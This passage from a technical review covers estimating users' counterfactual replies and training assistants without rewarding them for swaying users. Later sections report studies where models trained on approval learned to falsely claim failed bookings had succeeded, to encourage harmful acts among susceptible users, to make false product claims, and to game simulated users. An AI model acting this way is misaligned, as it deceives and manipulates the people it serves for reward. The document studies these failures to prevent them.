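The researchers tested ADWM against five other estimators in six comparisons. In five of these, they ranked versions of one agent that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The table gives the average rank correlation with the agents' real scores over all six:

| Estimator | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.48 |
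| Fitted prediction of future reward | 0.10 |
| Prediction from the logged states alone | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Plain weights | −0.61 |

The poor results for weighting are weak evidence about weights from a well-kept log. The logging agents used greedy decoding, so their true probabilities were 1 for the chosen action and 0 for any other. The researchers instead ran the models over the logged actions and used the token probabilities as proxies. The logging software had also replaced some invalid actions. In one case, the agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1." and the software executed "go to cabinet 1", so the proxy was the probability of something the agent hadn't written. The resulting weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and some doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10^20 for a score between 0 and 1.

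ADWM's correlations are also less impressive than they look, because an agent that acts at random more often usually scores lower. Ranking the five versions by their share of random actions, without using any data, gives correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 with the real scores. These are at least as high as ADWM's in all five comparisons. The researchers recognised this problem in one of the other estimators, which had correlations of about 0.9 everywhere until they removed its built-in dependence on the share of random actions. ADWM's correlation was 0.81 in the sixth comparison, which mixed versions of two agents and is a somewhat better test.

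The estimated scores themselves were far off. In the question-answering task, the agent without random actions scored 0.165, but ADWM's estimate was 0.508. In one household-game comparison, the real score fell from 0.25 to 0 as the agent became fully random, but the estimate fell only from 0.79 to 0.78. A simulator of users with errors like these would be useless for estimating an agreement rate. The researchers also found no consistent relation between the simulator's losses on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates, so the estimates need to be compared with real runs even when the simulator fits the log well.

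### Testing an estimate with real users

The most direct test is to let some users talk to the reference assistant from the first turn, and not use those conversations to fit the methods or choose between them. A hundred first replies give an agreement rate with a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect the over-agreeable simulator's error of 0.19. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 2,500 replies. If the developer tries ten simulators and keeps the one closest to the test result, she needs a fresh set of conversations to find out how accurate it is.

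Someone who already has real conversations with the reference assistant may still want the estimate, because she can test the method on a small set of those conversations and then use it for millions of training examples or for kinds of user too rare to appear in the test. But a method that works for one assistant may fail for another that differs more from the logging assistant, so the test should include several assistants that differ from it by varying amounts.

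The developer should assign users to assistants at random and over the same period. If users chose for themselves, those who dislike flattery might choose the plainer assistant. Each user should keep the same assistant throughout, because someone flattered on Monday may react differently to a plain answer on Tuesday. The analysis should include users who leave early, and the developer should cluster standard errors by user.

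A developer can also let the reference assistant write occasional turns during normal use. Before each turn, the system selects the reference assistant with a fixed probability ε, regardless of the conversation, and records the choice. When the reference assistant writes a turn, the user's next message is a real branched reply, which the developer can compare with a simulated reply to the same history. The comparison is fair even if the logging assistant uses a memory that the log omits, because the random choice does not depend on the user.

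These turns also fill gaps in support. Thomas and Brunskill note that the usual support condition generally rules out logs from deterministic policies, and random reference turns remove that obstacle. The weight for a single turn becomes

π_ref / ((1 − ε) · π_log + ε · π_ref)

which can't exceed 1/ε, however long the turn is. If the logging assistant always flatters and ε is 0.1, then 9% of turns in the new log are neutral. The weights are 0.11 for flattering turns and 10 for neutral ones, and a million replies have an effective sample size of about 111,000.

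Choosing the assistant at random for each turn is a poor replacement for randomly assigning users when estimating the average reply late in a conversation. With ε = 0.1, the reference assistant writes all of the first five turns in only ten out of a million conversations. Assigning it a tenth of the users instead would yield 100,000 such conversations, if nobody leaves early.

#### Quantities to compare

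Besides the agreement rate, the developer should compare the distributions of real and simulated replies, including how many users leave, how long their messages are, and how often they object or ask a question. She should do this separately for each kind of assistant turn and each position in the conversation, since errors can cancel in the overall average. She can also train a classifier to distinguish real from simulated replies to the same histories. If it does better than chance on new conversations, the distributions differ, though perhaps only in a way she doesn't care about, such as punctuation.

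She also needs to compare the estimated difference between the two assistants with the real difference. As the earlier examples showed, a simulator can get the logged rate right and the difference wrong, or the reverse. ADWM's evaluation relies on rank correlations, which don't show whether the rates or the size of the difference are correct.

An estimate can also pass because the test is too imprecise to detect its error. Suppose the estimated rate is 0.46 and the rate in the test conversations is 0.43, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.02 for each. The gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, but the 95% interval for the estimate's error extends to about 0.085. The developer should decide beforehand how large an error she can tolerate, and accept the estimate only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

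#### Individual replies can't be tested

None of these tests can confirm what Nadia, who agreed after flattery, would have written after a neutral turn, because every coupling with the right agreement rates predicts the same test results. The tests can reject a user model whose individual predictions don't average to the observed rate, but they can't distinguish between models that pass.

Showing Nadia both turns doesn't solve the problem. If she reads the neutral turn after replying to the flattering one, she has already been flattered and taken a position. If the developer waits a month, she may still remember the exchange, or she may have made up with her sister. If the developer instead asks her what she would have written, her answer may differ from the reply she would have given that afternoon.

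## Using the estimated replies in a training objective

A developer who trusts her estimates can train an assistant with the path-specific objective, which does not reward the assistant for swaying the user. She computes the reward using the reply the user would have given to the reference assistant instead of the user's actual reply.

### One training step

For a single assistant turn, training works as follows:

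1. The assistant in training reads the conversation so far, h_{t−1} and u_t, and writes a turn a_t.
2. The reference assistant reads the same text and writes its own turn, ā_t.
3. The user model reads h_{t−1}, u_t and ā_t, but not a_t, and writes the imputed reply ū_{t+1}.
4. A scorer computes the reward r(a_t, ū_{t+1}).
5. The learning algorithm makes a_t more likely if its reward was higher than that of other turns written at the same point, and less likely if it was lower.

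Suppose the reward is a quality score for the assistant's turn, plus 1 if the user agrees. Flattering turns have a quality of 0.5 and neutral turns 0.6:

| Turn by the assistant in training | Quality | Agreement, real reply | Total | Agreement, imputed reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

Training on real replies favours flattery even though the neutral turns are better. Using imputed replies instead makes training favour the neutral turns, but deserved approval no longer counts either. If users agree with a turn because it gives a better answer, only the quality score can reward the better answer.

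In this example, the developer could have dropped agreement from the reward, because adding 0.43 to every total doesn't change their ranking. Imputed replies are useful when the value of a turn depends on what the user would want next. For example, drafting a text to Nadia's sister is helpful only if Nadia wants to send one. Her imputed reply indicates whether she would want to, and the assistant can't increase its reward by talking her into it.

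However, the imputed reply responds to a turn that the assistant in training didn't write. If the reply is "No, I never told her", a scorer given it straight after a_t may penalise the assistant for an incoherent exchange that never took place. It is probably safer to extract a few facts from the reply, such as whether Nadia wants help with a message, and score a_t against those.

### What the imputed reply may depend on

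Farquhar and colleagues state that the imputed value must not depend on anything the current action influences, even indirectly. They rely on a result about causal diagrams: an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its reward. The objective removes the arrows from the action to the delicate variable, but an imputed value that depends on the action's effects restores a path.

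They add that the imputed value must not depend on the current policy, because otherwise the usual proofs that training converges would not apply. The reference assistant and the user model should therefore both stay fixed. If a developer kept refitting the user model to conversations with the assistant in training, that assistant could change its own reward.

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss user simulators, profiles or inferred noise, so what follows about them is inferred from their condition. A reply simulated from only the conversation before a_t satisfies the condition, because a_t could not have changed the simulator's input. An average from a reweighted log satisfies it too, since the log already existed when the assistant acted.

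A user profile written after the action can carry the action's effect into the simulated reply. For example, the earlier annotator's "agreeable" label is right for 90% of users. If the assistant in training flatters, 66% of users get the label, compared with 42% if it doesn't. A simulator given the label predicts that 87% of the labelled users and 8% of the others would agree with the reference assistant. The imputed agreement rate is then 0.60 if the assistant in training flatters and 0.41 if it doesn't. Flattery therefore raises the imputed rate by 0.19, almost two thirds of its advantage with real replies, although the simulated user never reads it. A profile based on conversations that ended before this one began would avoid the problem.

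Noise inferred from the user's real reply is a less clear case. If the user model is exactly right, the imputed agreement rate is 0.43 whatever the assistant does. But the inference uses a reply that the assistant influenced, so errors in the model can let that influence through. Here are the imputed rates for the over-agreeable simulator, using the coupling with the most overlap:

| Method | Assistant in training flatters | It writes a neutral turn |
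|---|---|---|
| Fresh simulation | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Simulation with inferred noise | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Correct value | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Using the inferred noise brings both estimates closer to the correct value, but it also gives the assistant a reward of 0.11 for flattery, so the less accurate method is safer for training here.

#### Several turns

Longer conversations give the assistant another way to gain from flattery. Suppose the developer imputes each user reply from the actual conversation so far, then trains every turn on the sum of all later rewards. The second imputed reply then depends on the first turn, which the assistant in training wrote. In the version of the running example where flattery has an after-effect, a flattering first turn raises the imputed agreement at the second reply from 0.43 to 0.61. The assistant therefore gains from flattery one turn later, though not immediately.

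To avoid this, the developer can run a separate conversation between the simulated user and the reference assistant from turn t onwards, and use it for all the later rewards that count towards a_t. If this separate conversation starts from the first turn, the imputed agreement rate at the second reply is 0.45 whatever the assistant in training wrote. The drawback is that the two conversations can drift onto different topics, so Nadia may be drafting a message with one assistant while her simulated counterpart discusses her feelings with the other. In the objective as Farquhar and colleagues define it, the assistant in training would also respond to the imputed replies in its later turns, and those replies may not fit its earlier turns.

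The other option is to let each reward affect only the turn that earned it. *MONA* (2025) does something similar with a training method that replaces credit for later rewards with an overseer's approval of each action. The paper uses the same result about causal diagrams to prove that the agent has no incentive to control states beyond the next one. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's immediate reply, so the agent would still have an incentive to influence that reply unless it were replaced with an imputed one.

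Such short-sighted training may produce a less capable assistant, because a clarifying question often helps only later in the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared training on single replies to real conversation openings with training over several turns. When the training over several turns used a simulator fitted to WildChat users, the assistant did better than the one trained on single replies, whichever simulator they used for testing. Training over several turns with a less realistic simulator did not reliably help.

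### Errors that training can exploit

Some errors in the imputed replies are the same whatever the assistant in training writes. These errors can distort what the assistant learns, but the assistant can't increase them. In the first table, replacing 0.43 with the over-agreeable simulator's 0.62 raises both totals by 0.19, so the neutral turn still scores better.

Constant errors do more harm when the reward depends on what the user wants. Suppose 30% of users would want help with a text message after talking to the reference assistant, but the simulator estimates 60%. A turn gets a reward of 1 if it offers a draft to a user who wants one or offers no draft to a user who doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The correct average reward is 0.3 for offering a draft and 0.7 for not offering one. The simulator gives 0.6 and 0.4 instead, so the assistant learns to offer drafts that most users don't want. However,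 because the error is constant, training the assistant can't push the estimate above 60%.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When the shoppers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of their purchases eventually became negative. One chatbot falsely claimed that televisions had 8K screens. When the shoppers instead gave feedback after a model had simulated how the purchase turned out, the value became positive. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, even if they contain errors, because its words don't affect those errors. Their method corrects for misleading claims, but the chatbot still influences what the shopper buys.

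An error that varies with the assistant's turn is more dangerous, because training pushes the assistant toward the turns where the error most favours it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports this in agents trained with a simulated user. Their rewards kept rising, but their performance with other models as the user got worse. The paper warns that agents can learn phrasings that make the simulated user give extra hints or more favourable replies.

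*ARGUS* (2026) found that such favours are common even without training. With its baseline simulators, 48.1% to 60.6% of the agents' successes came from conversations in which the simulated user broke its instructions. Many of these users gave away key information too early or accepted any compromise when the agent struggled.

In the training step above, the simulated user replies to the reference assistant, so the assistant in training can't directly prompt the simulated user for favourable replies. It can do so indirectly if its earlier turns are in the history that the simulator reads. The scorer also reads what the assistant in training writes, so the assistant can still exploit the scorer's errors.

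### Two experiments with recommendations

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks chose which articles to show. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best networks replaced the worst. This selection favored networks whose users had developed predictable tastes.

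The researchers changed only the score that decided which networks to copy. The new score used the preferences users would have had if a random recommender had chosen their articles, rather than their current preferences. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, preferences drifted less than with the ordinary score, and recommendations stayed about as accurate. Training took less than 15% longer. Freezing preferences at their starting values, or assuming a simple rule for how they change, worked nearly as well.

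Preferences still drifted, because the objective removed only the reward for changing them. In this simulation, people grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations cause some drift. An accurate recommender causes more, because it keeps showing people topics they already like. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. A language model that learned flattery from its original training data may keep flattering users after the reward for agreement is removed, and users will still react to it.

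A smaller test shows another limit. An agent must reach an ice cream, but a person is blocking the short path. After training on the new objective, the agent takes the long path instead of pushing the person into a river. But if it pushes them in by accident, it then takes the short path. Similarly, an assistant that changed a user's mind by accident might make use of the new opinion.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) learned the user model from a log instead of assuming they knew how preferences change. The log had 10,000 simulated users, each making about ten choices. They trained a neural network on the recommendations and choices to estimate users' preferences and predict how they would change with other recommenders. To do this, they had to assume how people choose, given their preferences. Their safe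 policy was a recommender that always shows a uniform mix of content.

They then trained a new recommender on simulated choices from this model. Its reward was the sum of how much users would enjoy the chosen items under their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with the safe recommender. Because the first term uses current preferences, this reward offsets the incentive to shift users' preferences but doesn't remove it.

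| Recommender trained with the learned user model | Enjoyment given current preferences | Sum of all three terms | Sum estimated by the user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for current enjoyment | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Rewarded for all three terms | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The new reward reduced current enjoyment somewhat but kept preferences much closer to those the researchers considered safe. The user model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the first one's sum by 3.81 and underestimated the second one's by 0.37. Most of the larger error was in the term for preferences under the safe recommender, where the true value was −1.83 and the estimate was 1.48. The error therefore depended on the recommender, so further training could exploit it. The log was also unusually favourable, since about 40% of the logged recommendations were the same uniform mix that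 the safe recommender shows.

Carroll and colleagues' general procedure infers a user's initial preferences from the choices she makes while using the recommender being trained. If that inference is imperfect, the recommender can influence the estimate, as with profiles written after the action. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem for the safe recommender. It always shows the same mix, so they could predict its effect on the whole population without looking at any individual's choices.

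### Language models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used the ordinary objective, in which simulated users react to the assistant being trained. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations that got the best and worst feedback. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and failed, and users reacted badly when it told them, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them.

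Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and treated everyone else appropriately. This would be hard to see in an average, because if encouragement raised approval among those users from 0.4 to 0.9, overall approval would rise by only 0.01. Developers should therefore look at susceptible users separately when testing an assistant.

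Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change.

The experiments used simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a small minority of real people giving such feedback would be enough for a model to learn to target them. Computing approval from imputed replies, which they did not test, should remove the reward for targeting these people, because their encouragement would no longer affect the approval used in training.

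### Current practice

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no work that trains a conversational assistant on the replies users would have given to a reference assistant. Simulated users normally respond to the assistant being trained. *MIMESIS* (2026) keeps its user simulator fixed during training, but the simulator still replies to the agent being trained. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant to maximise its average rating over a conversation, and in one version the simulated user gives the ratings. That objective reintroduces the incentive that Williams and colleagues studied.

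*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent method. The assistant drafts a message, predicts the user's reply, and revises the draft if it expects the user to be dissatisfied. After each training conversation, the researchers ask the simulated user how it would have replied to every discarded draft, and train the assistant to predict these replies. The assistant's accuracy on a mathematics task was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for standard reinforcement learning.

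The replies to discarded drafts don't affect the reward, which depends on task success and the user's effort in the actual conversation. To adapt the method to the path-specific objective, a developer would show the simulated user the reference assistant's turn and use the simulated user's reply in the reward. She would also have to hide the drafts from the simulator, because the one Zeng and colleagues use reads the assistant's earlier drafts and predictions from the same round, so the assistant in training could use them to influence the imputed reply.
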